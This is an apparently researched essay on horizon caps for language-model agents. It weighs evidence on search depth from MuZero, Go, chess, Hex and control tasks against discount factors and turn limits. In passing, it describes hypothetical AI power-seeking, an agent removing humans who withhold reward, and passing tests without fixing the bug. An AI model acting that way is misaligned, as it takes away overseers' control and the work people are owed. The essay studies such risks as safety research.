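# Does evidence on planning horizons from games and model-based reinforcement learning apply to language-model agents?

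## What is a horizon cap, and why is its cost estimated from games?

A horizon cap is a deliberate limit on how far ahead an artificial agent looks, acts or earns reward. Examples include a chess program that examines only its next two moves and a coding assistant that must stop after thirty commands and hand the work back to a person. Some researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI want horizon caps on language-model agents, which are language models that act over many turns through tools, code or a browser.

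Whether developers would accept such a limit depends largely on how much worse it makes the agent. The cleanest measurements of this come from chess, Go, Atari video games and simulated machines, where a short search often does nearly as well as a long one. Language-model agents mostly plan in prose, have no search tree, and work in settings that nobody can write down as a set of rules. It is far from clear how well the measurements apply to them.

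### The parts of an agent

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, sets out the main terms in its first chapter. The table applies them to a chess program and to a coding agent repairing an online shop that charges sales tax twice on discounted orders.

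| Term | Meaning | Chess program | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Whatever chooses the actions | The program playing White | The language model, plus the software that runs its commands |
| Policy | The rule that turns a situation into an action, or into probabilities over actions | In this position, develop the knight | Given the bug report and the files read so far, open the checkout code |
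| Reward | A number from the environment that defines the goal | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and for every move before the end | 1 if the shop's tests pass at the end, otherwise 0 |
| Value function | A learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation | A pawn up with a safe king: probably winning | Faulty line found, failing test written: probably going to succeed |
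| World model | Whatever the agent uses to predict what its actions will lead to | The rules of chess and a guess at the opponent's reply | An expectation that changing the tax function will break the invoice page |
| Tree search | Trying out branching sequences of actions in the world model before choosing one | Each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply | Three candidate fixes, the predicted test results for each, then follow-ups to the best |

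An agent that learns by trial and error and also uses a world model, to plan or to train, does model-based reinforcement learning.

Reward and value are easy to confuse. Under the chess rewards in the table, capturing the opponent's queen earns no reward, but it raises the value of the position because a player with an extra queen usually wins. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the book's third chapter, Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding the program for captures, since it might then learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. The distinction matters for horizon caps because a value function summarizes the distant future in a number that is available now. A program with a good value function can look two moves ahead and still pick moves that benefit it forty moves later.

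The coding agent fits the scheme less well. It never sees the whole state of the shop's software, only what its commands have printed so far, so *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines such an agent's policy as a function of its entire history. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training divides credit among a model's actions, counts each complete response as one action. A turn is one response plus the environment's reply. The reward usually arrives only at the end, when the task has succeeded or failed. In one software-repair setup that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per task.

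The last row of the table covers tree search, which a coding agent could do but normally doesn't. A typical agent writes some reasoning, issues a command and reads the result. Any lookahead happens inside the reasoning, which has no depth setting to turn down.

### Three different caps

A horizon cap can limit search depth, the optimization horizon or the interaction budget. Search depth is how many future steps an agent simulates before it chooses its next action. The optimization horizon is how many later steps' rewards count toward an action's credit during training. The interaction budget is the maximum number of turns, or amount of context (text the model can take in at once), that an agent may use on one task.

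The word "myopic" can refer to either of these. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Planning Horizon*, uses it for an agent that looks one step ahead when it plans. Sutton and Barto use it for an agent whose objective includes only the immediate reward.

Suppose the full repair of the shop's tax bug takes about forty turns. Early on, the agent could patch the faulty line or first write a test that reproduces the double charge. Writing the test takes a turn or two and helps much later, when another edit brings the bug back and the test catches it.

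An agent with a search depth of one may well write the test. It simulates nothing beyond its next command, but it can learn to write a test first if training rewards finished repairs over thousands of tasks. Its search is short, but its optimization horizon and interaction budget are long.

If the agent has a deep search and a large budget, but training credits each turn only with that turn's reward, then training doesn't encourage it to write the test, because doing so earns nothing that turn. This is true even if the agent runs for two hundred turns and reasons about all of them. It might still write the test because it learned the practice from human code. A trainer can also supply the missing incentive with an approval reward, which is an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) do in *MONA*.

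A five-turn budget imposes a different limit. An agent that learned from finished repairs could plan the whole repair, including the test, in its first paragraph of reasoning and then run out of turns before finding the faulty line.

Different caps can also produce the same visible behaviour. In an experiment in *GEM* (2025), a small language model had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50 and was told "higher" or "lower" after each guess. When training put less weight on later rewards, the model learned to finish in fewer turns, close to the average of about 5.6 needed when each guess halves the range. Other teams had sought similar efficiency by adjusting the maximum number of turns. Someone who saw only the short transcripts could not tell whether the reward weighting or a turn limit had produced them.

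A one-turn optimization horizon is also ordinary, and training over many turns is the newer practice. When developers tune a chatbot on people's preferences between answers, each training episode ends after a single response, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out, so later turns cannot affect the reward.

### The discount factor and the effective horizon

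Between counting only the next reward and counting all of them there is a sliding scale. Its setting is the discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent's objective is then the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the reward straight after the action, R₂ the next one, and so on. If every reward equals 1 and γ is below 1, the sum comes to 1/(1−γ). That figure is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which discounted rewards still matter. With γ = 0.95 it is 1/0.05, or 20 steps. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. Setting γ to 0 leaves one step, and setting it to 1 removes the discount altogether, so that the horizon runs to the end of the task. (The phrase has a rival use: *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) employs it for a measure of how much experience an environment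 takes to learn.)

Discounting reduces the weight of future rewards gradually, with no sharp cutoff. At γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away keeps about 36% of its weight, and one 60 steps away keeps about 5%.

A value of γ also doesn't specify a cap until the step is defined. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on controlling an experimental type of engine, uses the same rule of thumb and notes that the horizon counts steps. An agent that acts twice as often therefore needs twice as many steps to cover the same stretch of real time. The problem is especially large for language models, because a step can be a turn or a token. The averages Zhang cites work out to about 2,000 tokens per turn. A γ of 0.99 per turn would give a horizon of about 100 turns, longer than that whole repair job, while a γ of 0.99 per token would give one of about 100 tokens,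 or a twentieth of a turn.

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, which means they don't discount future rewards, and many setups give a single reward at the end. The first turn of a 64-turn repair then gets full credit for the success. With γ = 0.99 per turn it would get 53%, and with γ = 0.95 only 4%.

### Why limit the horizon at all?

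An agent mostly benefits later from resources, freedom from interference and control over its own grading. The safety argument for a horizon cap is that an agent has less reason to seek these things if it gains nothing from distant outcomes.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) worked out a version of this for small idealized environments in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their running example, an agent is at a fork. On the left, it can settle in one room or shuttle between that room and a second where it cannot stay. On the right, it can settle in either of two rooms. They prove that more reward functions favour going right than left, because the right side has a copy of everything on the left and something extra.

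They also measure power, defined as how well the agent could do from a given place, averaged over many possible goals. If each room's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the right-hand room scores 2/3 whatever the discount factor γ. The left-hand room also scores about 2/3 when γ is near 0, but falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, so the advantage of having more options grows with the horizon. At γ = 0 the agent compares only the rewards one step away, and if those follow the same distribution, it is as likely to go left as right. These results apply to optimal policies, which trained systems only approximate.

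In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show that agents will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, which they would have to show to establish an existential risk. Money would serve many of a person's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they value other things too. If Thorstad is right, a cap protects against a less likely danger and justifies a smaller sacrifice.

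In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and controlling the resources needed to make them. They define such agents as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. They argue that if people may at some point withhold reward from a system built to maximize it, the system has a strong incentive to remove those people from the loop if it can. They extend this argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general, and add that safety tests are unlikely to expose the tendency in a capable enough agent.

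Michael Cohen, the lead author, described a permitted alternative in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. His "Boxed Myopic AI" works with a person inside a sealed room and counts only the reward it receives during the current episode. The episode ends before the door opens, so later events outside the room can't affect that reward. This caps the optimization horizon, though the agent could still understand how its actions affect the rest of the world.

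Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, caps the interaction budget instead. Osogami assumes that designers can make each action harmless, but that nobody can guarantee that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimized actions is safe. In the simplest version, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions carry very low risk. At the limit, the agent stops or consults a person. The cap can count only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, and leave out individual tokens and internal reasoning. An agent could then reason for any length of time between actions, and its training could reward outcomes arbitrarily far off. The definition in *Science* has the reverse gap, because it excludes an agent that runs for a very long time if nothing in the agent's design favours long-run plans.

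### The inference from games

A cap's competitiveness cost is the performance that a developer gives up by adopting it. If a capped coding agent completes 58 repairs out of 100 and an uncapped rival completes 60, a developer might accept the difference for safety. If the figures are 20 and 60, customers will go to the rival and few developers will adopt the cap by choice. Cohen concedes that the boxed agent could not deal with the economy at high frequency, and the interviewer, Jakub Kraus, replied that ordinary business pressure favours AI without the constraint. Osogami accepts that a limit on autonomous actions would slow the growth of agents' abilities, and intends it to. A law can impose a cap that sharply reduces performance, but the loss would give developers a reason to evade the law or move development abroad. Cohen already expects that other countries would need treaties or restrictions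 on hardware.

Games make it convenient to measure how much a horizon cap reduces performance. The rules are exact, the score is unambiguous, and a researcher can run both a shallow and a deep search from the same position. With software agents, even replaying a situation is awkward because, as Zhang points out, feeding a model the text of an earlier session does not restore that session's environment.

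The hopeful argument from games then runs as follows:

1. Game-playing and control agents with a capped horizon lose little.
2. Language-model agents resemble them in whatever made the loss small.
3. So horizon caps on language-model agents are cheap.

Support for the first premise comes from programs such as DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a world model and searches in it, and from simulated control. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares planners that look one, five and nine steps ahead on one control task. Five steps did far better than one, but nine ended up no better than five. However, each planner scored a plan by adding the rewards along the way to a learned estimate of the long-run value near its end, so the cap shortened the search but left the goal just as long-term. Such experiments are evidence about search depth, but they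 don't directly estimate how much a lower γ or a limit on turns would hurt performance. The argument therefore fails if "capped" refers to search depth in line 1 but to γ or turns in line 3.

The second premise is harder to judge because we need to know why the loss was small. If a good value function kept it small, a language-model agent needs an equivalent, either in a separate network or implicit in its behavior.

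People can also use games to argue that a cap on language-model agents would have a high cost, because unusual foresight decided the result in some games and open-ended work resembles those games. The best-known example is Move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and recognized it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with their method, which has a one-step optimization horizon, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance.

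Move 37 is weaker evidence than it looks of how much performance a horizon cap would lose. AlphaGo searched ahead and had also trained on the results of whole games, so we can't tell from the move how much performance would be lost to a shallower search and how much to a shorter optimization horizon. Go also has a perfectly specified reward. In open-ended work, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a strategy that baffles experts may be a discovery or a bad strategy that scores well because the reward is wrong. If a capped coding agent scores lower on the shop's tests, it may have missed a clever repair or a way to pass the tests without fixing the tax bug.

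## How much do game-playing and control agents lose when they search less deeply?

In most of the video games and simulated-control tasks that researchers have tried, agents lose little when they search a few steps ahead instead of many, and often not much more when they stop searching entirely after training. In Go and chess, however, searching during play makes an enormous difference. The evidence for small losses comes mainly from experiments on MuZero, which are easy to overinterpret without knowing what MuZero's search does.

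### How MuZero searches

MuZero learns its world model instead of starting with the rules of the game. Before each real action it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one position at a time. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Encode the position. A neural network turns recent observations (the last four frames, in an Atari game) into a list of numbers called a hidden state. This is the root of the tree.
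2. Simulate moves. From the root, the program follows promising actions down the tree until it comes to one it hasn't tried. The learned model predicts the reward for that action and the hidden state it leads to.
3. Score the leaf. For this new position, or leaf, the network estimates the value. It also produces a policy prior, which is a probability for each action before any searching.
4. Back the values up. The program adds the discounted rewards along the path to the leaf's discounted value, and uses the sum to update a running average for every action on the path.
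5. Act. After a set number of simulations, 50 in most of these experiments, the program chooses a real action, favouring those it visited most often. Then it starts again from the next real position.

The second step needs a rule for which actions count as promising. At each position the program follows the action with the highest score, where

score = Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's average value so far, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. P is its prior probability, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all actions in that state. The full rule has one more term, which hardly matters in searches this small. Suppose N is 16. One action has a prior of 0.5, 12 tries and an average value of 0.55, so it scores 0.74. Another has a prior of 0.3, 3 tries and an average value of 0.45, so it scores 0.83. The search tries the second action next because it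 has hardly explored it, even though its average value is lower so far.

In the fourth step, a short search picks up information about the distant future. Suppose a simulation ends two imagined moves ahead, the model predicts rewards of 0 and 1 for those moves, the leaf's value is 10 and γ is 0.99. The backed-up estimate is 0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.99² × 10, or about 10.8, and the value function supplies about nine-tenths of it. Hamrick and colleagues used a γ of 0.995 for Atari and the control tasks and 0.99 for Sokoban, which gives effective horizons of 200 and 100 steps. They kept these values fixed while they varied the search, so their results concern search depth, with a long optimization horizon throughout.

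MuZero also learns from its searches. Training moves the policy prior towards the visit counts, so the next time a similar position comes up, the network immediately favours the move that previously took 50 simulations to find. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish planning that picks an action for the current situation from planning that improves the agent's stored estimates ahead of time. MuZero's search does both, so limiting it could make the agent choose worse actions now and also learn less.

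### Taking the search away

Hamrick and colleagues separated these effects on eight tasks. Five were games: Ms. Pacman and Hero on Atari, Minipacman (a toy version of Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) and Go on a small 9×9 board. In the other three, from the DeepMind Control Suite, the agent controlled a simulated body. It had to swing up and balance a double pendulum (Acrobot), make a cheetah run or make a humanoid stand. Full MuZero was strong on all eight tasks, solving 97% of the Sokoban puzzles and winning 72% of its Go games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur.

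They then trained versions of MuZero that used search in only some of the places where MuZero normally uses it. They scored these versions on a scale where 0 is an untrained network's score and 100 is full MuZero's.

| Variant | Search behind the training targets | Actions during training | Actions when tested | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-Step | One step deep | From the policy prior | From the policy prior | 46.7 |
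| Learn | Full | From the policy prior | From the policy prior | 68.5 |
| Data | One step deep | From full search | From the policy prior | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Full | From full search | From the policy prior | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Full | From full search | From full search | 100 |

One-Step is as close to an agent without planning as the design allows, and its model learns to predict only one step ahead instead of five. Learn adds deep search only to work out what the policy should have done. Data adds it only to pick actions during training, so the agent sees better play and learns from it. The two uses of search help about equally, and their benefits mostly add together when both are used.

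Two complete failures don't show up in the medians. Learn did no better than an untrained network on Acrobot, and Data scored zero on Sokoban. But Data slightly outperformed full MuZero on Hero and Minipacman.

Limiting search lowers an agent's score much more when the limit applies in training as well as at deployment. An agent that searched freely in training but not at all at deployment would lose about 10 points on the median task. An agent limited to one-step lookahead in training, with no search at deployment, would lose more than half its score. In a separate test of fully trained agents on the seven tasks other than Go, Hamrick and colleagues found that removing search at test time lowered performance by 7.4 percentage points.

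That average is a poor guide to any particular task, as the Learn+Data scores show. The last column gives the result of the depth experiment described below the table.

| Task | Score with no search when tested (full MuZero = 100) | Effect of deeper search during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hero | 100.3 | None detected |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | Worse |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | None detected |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | Better |
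| Sokoban | 88.1 | Better |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | None detected |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | Better |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | Better |

Without search, the Go program's win rate against Pachi fell from 72% to 40%. Acrobot's score fell from 620 to 203.

### How deep does the search have to go?

In the depth experiment, Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited. When a simulation reached the limit, the program stopped it and backed up the value function's estimate. They kept the number of simulations the same, so shallow trees got as much computation as deep ones.

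Search depth didn't matter much in most of the tasks. Agents limited to two steps still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go, where the researchers had expected deep search to help most. The Sokoban result is surprising because a single wrong push can leave a box stuck and make the puzzle unsolvable.

They also varied how far down the tree the program used the scoring rule to choose between actions. Below that depth, it sampled actions from the policy prior. Changing the depth made a difference only in Go. In the other environments, then, the program could learn a strong policy without most of the tree-search procedure.

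This doesn't prove that capping search depth does little harm to performance, because deeper search did help in half of the tasks. In Go, the rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96, so deeper search was nearly always better, although searching two steps ahead already gave much of the benefit.

The more serious problem is that the depth limits applied only during training. When Hamrick and colleagues scored the resulting agents, all of them played from the policy prior without searching. The depth-two agent's Go play was "reasonable" compared with an agent that beats Pachi 40% of the time, whereas the full program beats Pachi 72% of the time. The experiment shows that a shallow search produces good enough training targets, but not how much a finished program would lose by searching two moves ahead during play instead of twenty. A limit on search during play is probably what most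 people have in mind.

### More search can make things worse

The amount of search during training mattered more than its depth. Raising the number of simulations had a strong effect in all eight tasks, though past a certain point it lowered the score in many of them. In Ms. Pacman, the agent learned well with only two simulations per move.

Extra search after training helped even less. When Hamrick and colleagues gave finished agents up to 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with their usual budgets. An obvious possible cause was the learned model, whose errors accumulate over long imagined sequences, so they replaced it with the real simulator, which makes no errors. The gain over the usual budget was still only about 2 points at the median. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator gave the agent information it couldn't normally see,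 such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

Search with a perfect model can still perform badly when its value estimates are off. The clearest evidence comes from breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper, ignores the policy prior and picks the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of it, even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations amount to a complete one-step lookahead, yet the agent still did much worse than it would have by following the policy prior. Hamrick and colleagues think the value function is unreliable for actions that the policy would rarely take. Ordinary tree search mostly avoids those actions because the prior steers it away, but breadth-first search tries them all and picks any that the value function badly overrates.

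A cap on search depth can remove long imagined sequences that were hurting performance. But the shallower the search, the more each decision depends on the value function, which the cap does not make more accurate.

Search also did not make up for missing experience. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the real simulator helped somewhat, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Searching with the learned model helped very little, and performance dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations.

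### Go, chess and Hex

Competitive board games look very different. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a summary of DeepMind's work on the program AlphaGo Zero.

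*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the strength of the open-source Go program KataGo with and without search. The network alone has an Elo rating of about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. Searching with eight simulations per move adds roughly 325 points, enough to place it among the world's top 500 players. Beyond 128 simulations KataGo is superhuman, and at 512 its rating is about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human. By the Elo formula, the network without search would win about one game in 25,000 against the version with 512 simulations. I would treat that last figure with caution, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and gaps measured this way may not carry over to human opponents. But the gap would still be very large if the estimate were off by several hundred points.

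In Hamrick and colleagues' 9×9 Go experiments, search raised the win rate from 40% to 72%, which the same formula converts to about 230 Elo points. On their 100-point scale, the loss without search looked like a bit under half, while KataGo's loss would round to 100%. Scores in Ms. Pacman or Cheetah don't depend on an opponent, but in a contest even a modest weakness can lead to a long run of defeats. A developer who worries about uncapped rivals is closer to being in a contest.

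These figures measure the size of a search, though, rather than its depth. Eight simulations reach at most eight moves ahead, and usually fewer. Increasing the number to 512 makes the tree wider as well as deeper, so we can't tell from KataGo's ratings how much strength it would keep with 512 simulations and a limit of two moves.

With search, the open-source chess engine Leela competes with Stockfish to be the strongest engine. A bot that used only Leela's policy network reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) places that clearly below the best humans and far above most amateurs. Leela recovers some of the lost strength with a single step of lookahead, in which it tries every legal move and chooses the one with the best value. Essentially the same procedure ruined MuZero's play in Sokoban, so Leela's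 value estimates are presumably more reliable than MuZero's on moves the agent wouldn't normally play.

The paper also has evidence that the network looks ahead within its internal computation. If so, switching off a program's search doesn't switch off all of its lookahead, and some of the network-only bots' performance may come from planning that a depth setting can't limit. Capping search would then seem to hurt performance less, partly because it leaves some planning in place.

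Search can improve play without building a tree. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) compares several search methods in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. With 800 simulations per move, every method clearly beat the network without search, and the differences between methods were much smaller. A treeless method that adjusts its simulated play as it goes came within about 20 Elo points of Monte Carlo tree search. A simpler method without these adjustments was about 65 points weaker still and gained less from additional simulations.

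A better network can replace some of the search. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol, while using a simpler search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this tradeoff in Hex. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, then had snapshots of the 9×9 models play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Larger trees made a given model substantially stronger. But with each tenfold increase in training computation, a player needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a tree with a single position.

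Tenfold more training was also worth about 500 Elo points in Jones's experiments. Together, the two results imply that an agent whose search is cut to a fifteenth loses around 500 points, and so wins about one game in twenty against the original, unless the developer compensates. Training the agent ten times as much would recover the points. So in Hex, a cap on search mainly increases the training needed to reach a given level of play rather than putting that level out of reach, at least on boards this small, where Jones's best agents were on a par with perfect play. A rival with the same training budget and no cap would still be ahead until both reached perfect play.

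However, all of Jones's models searched 64 positions per move during training, so the extra training that replaced search at play time also used search. This fits with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that MuZero needs search more for learning than for acting. Neither result shows that an agent could do without search in both training and play.

### Longer plans in simulated control

Agents that control simulated bodies often plan differently. *HaM-World* (2026) describes one that generates 128 sequences of actions, scores each by its predicted rewards plus the value of the state it ends in, and keeps the best 16. The agent samples new sequences around those and repeats this for six rounds. It then carries out the first action of the resulting plan and plans again. The agent's search depth is the number of actions in each sequence, normally six.

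To see whether a longer horizon would help, the researchers took trained agents and changed only that number.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return, and at how many steps | Return at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole (swing up a pole on a cart) | 58.9 | 63.6 at 12 | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah (run) | 184.4 | 196.2 at 14 | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 150.6 | 150.6 at 6 | 126.0 | −16.3% |
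| Finger (spin an object) | 254.0 | 254.0 at 6 | 36.0 | −85.8% |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. Planning 20 steps ahead took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The researchers attribute the decline at longer horizons to prediction errors that build up along the imagined sequence. On the finger task, the error in the predicted state was 16 times as large after 20 steps as after three. Since the agent observes the world again before every action, it seldom needs accurate predictions that far ahead.

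Prediction error may not be the only cause. The planner had 128 candidate sequences whether they were 6 or 20 actions long, and good long sequences are harder to find by chance. The agents had also trained with a six-step planner and for only 100,000 environment steps. With a better model and a more thorough search, the best horizon might well be longer.

The experiment shows that searching past a moderate depth can be useless or harmful. It provides little evidence about how much a tight cap on depth hurts performance, because the shortest search it compares is six steps. The shielding study did test shorter searches. It compared planners that look one, five and nine steps ahead, and looking one step ahead was much worse than looking five.

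Lin, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Plan Value Estimation*, also found that an intermediate plan length worked best. In their method, the policy proposes a plan of several actions, a learned value function estimates the return from the whole plan, and training adjusts the policy to raise that estimate. They compared plans of 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Learning was fastest at first with plans of three and five steps, but plans of one and three steps were later more stable and reached better scores, so three steps worked best overall.

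The problem with long plans here was the value function. Its estimates for plans of 5 and 10 steps were much further from the true returns and varied more, so the policy learned from unreliable estimates. This result comes from only one task and, like the MuZero depth experiment, concerns planning during training, since the trained agent acts without planning.

### Which tasks need the search?

The tasks where search during play hardly matters are mostly ones where a trained policy can react to what it currently observes, such as running, standing or dodging ghosts. The agent gets a new observation a moment later and can correct a small mistake. Search matters most against an opponent, because the opponent will look for the line of play that the policy overlooked.

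Acrobot doesn't fit this pattern neatly. It has no opponent, yet shallower search reduced performance more in Acrobot than in Go. The agent earns almost nothing until the pendulum is up, but sparse rewards alone don't explain the loss, because Hero's rewards are also sparse and performance there didn't fall. In Sokoban, a policy with no lookahead kept 88% of the full program's score, even though the game's irreversible moves and long solutions seem to require planning. People's sense of which tasks require planning is evidently not very reliable, so we should be wary of confident guesses about whether software engineering does.

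Hamrick and colleagues warned that if deep or complex planning is as often unnecessary as their results suggest, many popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, may not fully test an agent's ability to do sophisticated reasoning. They added that they had studied agents trained on a single task, in settings that were mostly deterministic and fully visible. Shallow search may lose little because a good value function makes up for the missing lookahead, or because the task never required much lookahead. Only the first explanation would be encouraging for agents on harder tasks, and for most of the eight tasks, the scores don't show which is correct.

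## Why can a short search work, and what changes when the goal itself is cut short?

A chess program with a good value function still plays to win the whole game when it looks only two moves ahead, so limiting its search leaves its goal the same. Lowering the discount factor changes the goal, and an agent that gives a distant reward almost no weight won't pursue it, however far ahead it searches.

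Some arithmetic shows how different the losses from the two changes can be.

### How a value function carries the long run

AlphaGo Zero searches in much the same way as MuZero. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the program plays games against itself, labels every position with the game's final result, +1 or −1, and adjusts its network so that the value estimates move towards those labels. If a game lasts 230 moves, the position at move 30 gets a label from 200 moves later.

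MuZero can train its value function without waiting for the end of a game. Hamrick and colleagues describe the training target as the next n real rewards plus a discounted estimate, from MuZero's own search, of all later rewards. Suppose n is 5 and the only reward is 40 steps away. At first, only the value estimates for situations within about five steps of the reward reflect it. Those estimates then enter the targets for situations five steps further back, and so on to the start. A small n may slow learning, but the discount factor, not n, shortens the goal by giving later rewards less weight.

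*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a planner that must steer around an obstacle. The routes to the left and right look equally good within its planning horizon, but a puddle that would lower the reward lies on the right, just beyond the last planned step. The planner goes left because the learned value at the end of the right-hand route is lower.

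Training can also store long-range judgement in a policy, as in the chess bots that play well from Leela's policy network alone.

This makes a cap on search depth less useful for safety. The cap reduces performance little when the value function or policy already accounts for distant outcomes, but in that case the agent is still pursuing those outcomes. The safety argument for a horizon cap was that the agent would have less reason to pursue them.

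### How much can a shallow search lose?

There is a formula for the worst case. Suppose an agent has an exact world model, considers every sequence of h actions, and scores each by its discounted rewards plus the discounted value of the situation it ends in. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Let ε be the value function's largest error in any situation. Compared with optimal behaviour, the agent loses at most

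2γʰε / (1 − γ)

With a one-step search, an agent whose value estimates are off by at most ε can lose at most 2γε/(1−γ) in return compared with the optimal policy. This bound comes from Singh and Yee, and *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) uses it as a starting point. The value function might underrate the better of two actions by ε and overrate the worse one by ε. Choosing the worse one then loses up to 2γε, where γ discounts for the one-step delay. If the agent makes a mistake of that size at every step, the total loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon.

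The extension to h steps follows from an observation in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018). An h-step search chooses the same action as a one-step search that uses the original value function updated by h−1 rounds of lookahead. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Replacing ε with γʰ⁻¹ε in the one-step result gives the formula above.

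With γ = 0.99, the formula gives these limits:

| Search depth | Largest value error | Most the agent can lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| 10 steps | 0.01 | 1.81 |
| 70 steps | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 step | 0.005 | 0.99 |

Searching ten steps ahead instead of one lowers the limit by only 9%, while halving the value error halves the limit. To halve it by searching further, the agent would have to look about 70 steps ahead, which means covering around 10²¹ sequences even with only two actions at each step.

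Search depth matters more when the effective horizon is short. At γ = 0.9 and a value error of 0.01, searching ten steps instead of one lowers the limit from 0.18 to 0.07, because the first ten steps carry a good part of the total weight that discounting gives to rewards.

The formula explains why a good value function can make up for a shallow search, but it predicts actual losses poorly. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible total at γ = 0.99 is 100, so a loss of 1.98 is about 2% of that total. But a value error of 0.01 is very small on that scale. With a more realistic error of 1, the formula's limit on the loss would be 198, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 100.

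The result also depends on when the agent replans. Sikchi and colleagues give a smaller limit for longer searches, with 1 − γʰ in the denominator, which would be about 0.19 for the ten-step search in the table. It applies to an agent that carries out all ten planned actions before replanning, since that agent can go wrong only once every ten steps. An agent that replans after every action, like MuZero, can keep putting off the best option because waiting one more step always looks slightly better. Its loss can come arbitrarily close to the larger limit.

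A deeper search also helps more if the agent uses it for training. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni et al., 2018) analyses an agent that repeatedly searches h steps ahead, improves its policy and re-estimates its value function, with an error of up to ε each time. If the search is exact and the agent learns from values found inside the search tree, as the paper recommends, its eventual loss is at most 2γʰε/((1−γ)(1−γʰ)). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound falls from 198 to about 19 when the search goes from one step to ten. The bounds are too loose to be useful as absolute numbers, but the tenfold drop is consistent with the MuZero results, in which search helped more with learning than with acting.

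### When the value function is wrong

In these formulas, ε is the largest error in any situation, including those the agent has almost never met. Errors in these unfamiliar situations probably explain why breadth-first search ruined MuZero's play.

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, found a similar failure in Atari games. They took agents that had already learned to play well without search and added a search of every action sequence up to a fixed depth. The search used the game's own simulator, so its world model was exact, but it still often lowered the score, in some cases to the level of random play. The drop was largest when the search looked only one step ahead.

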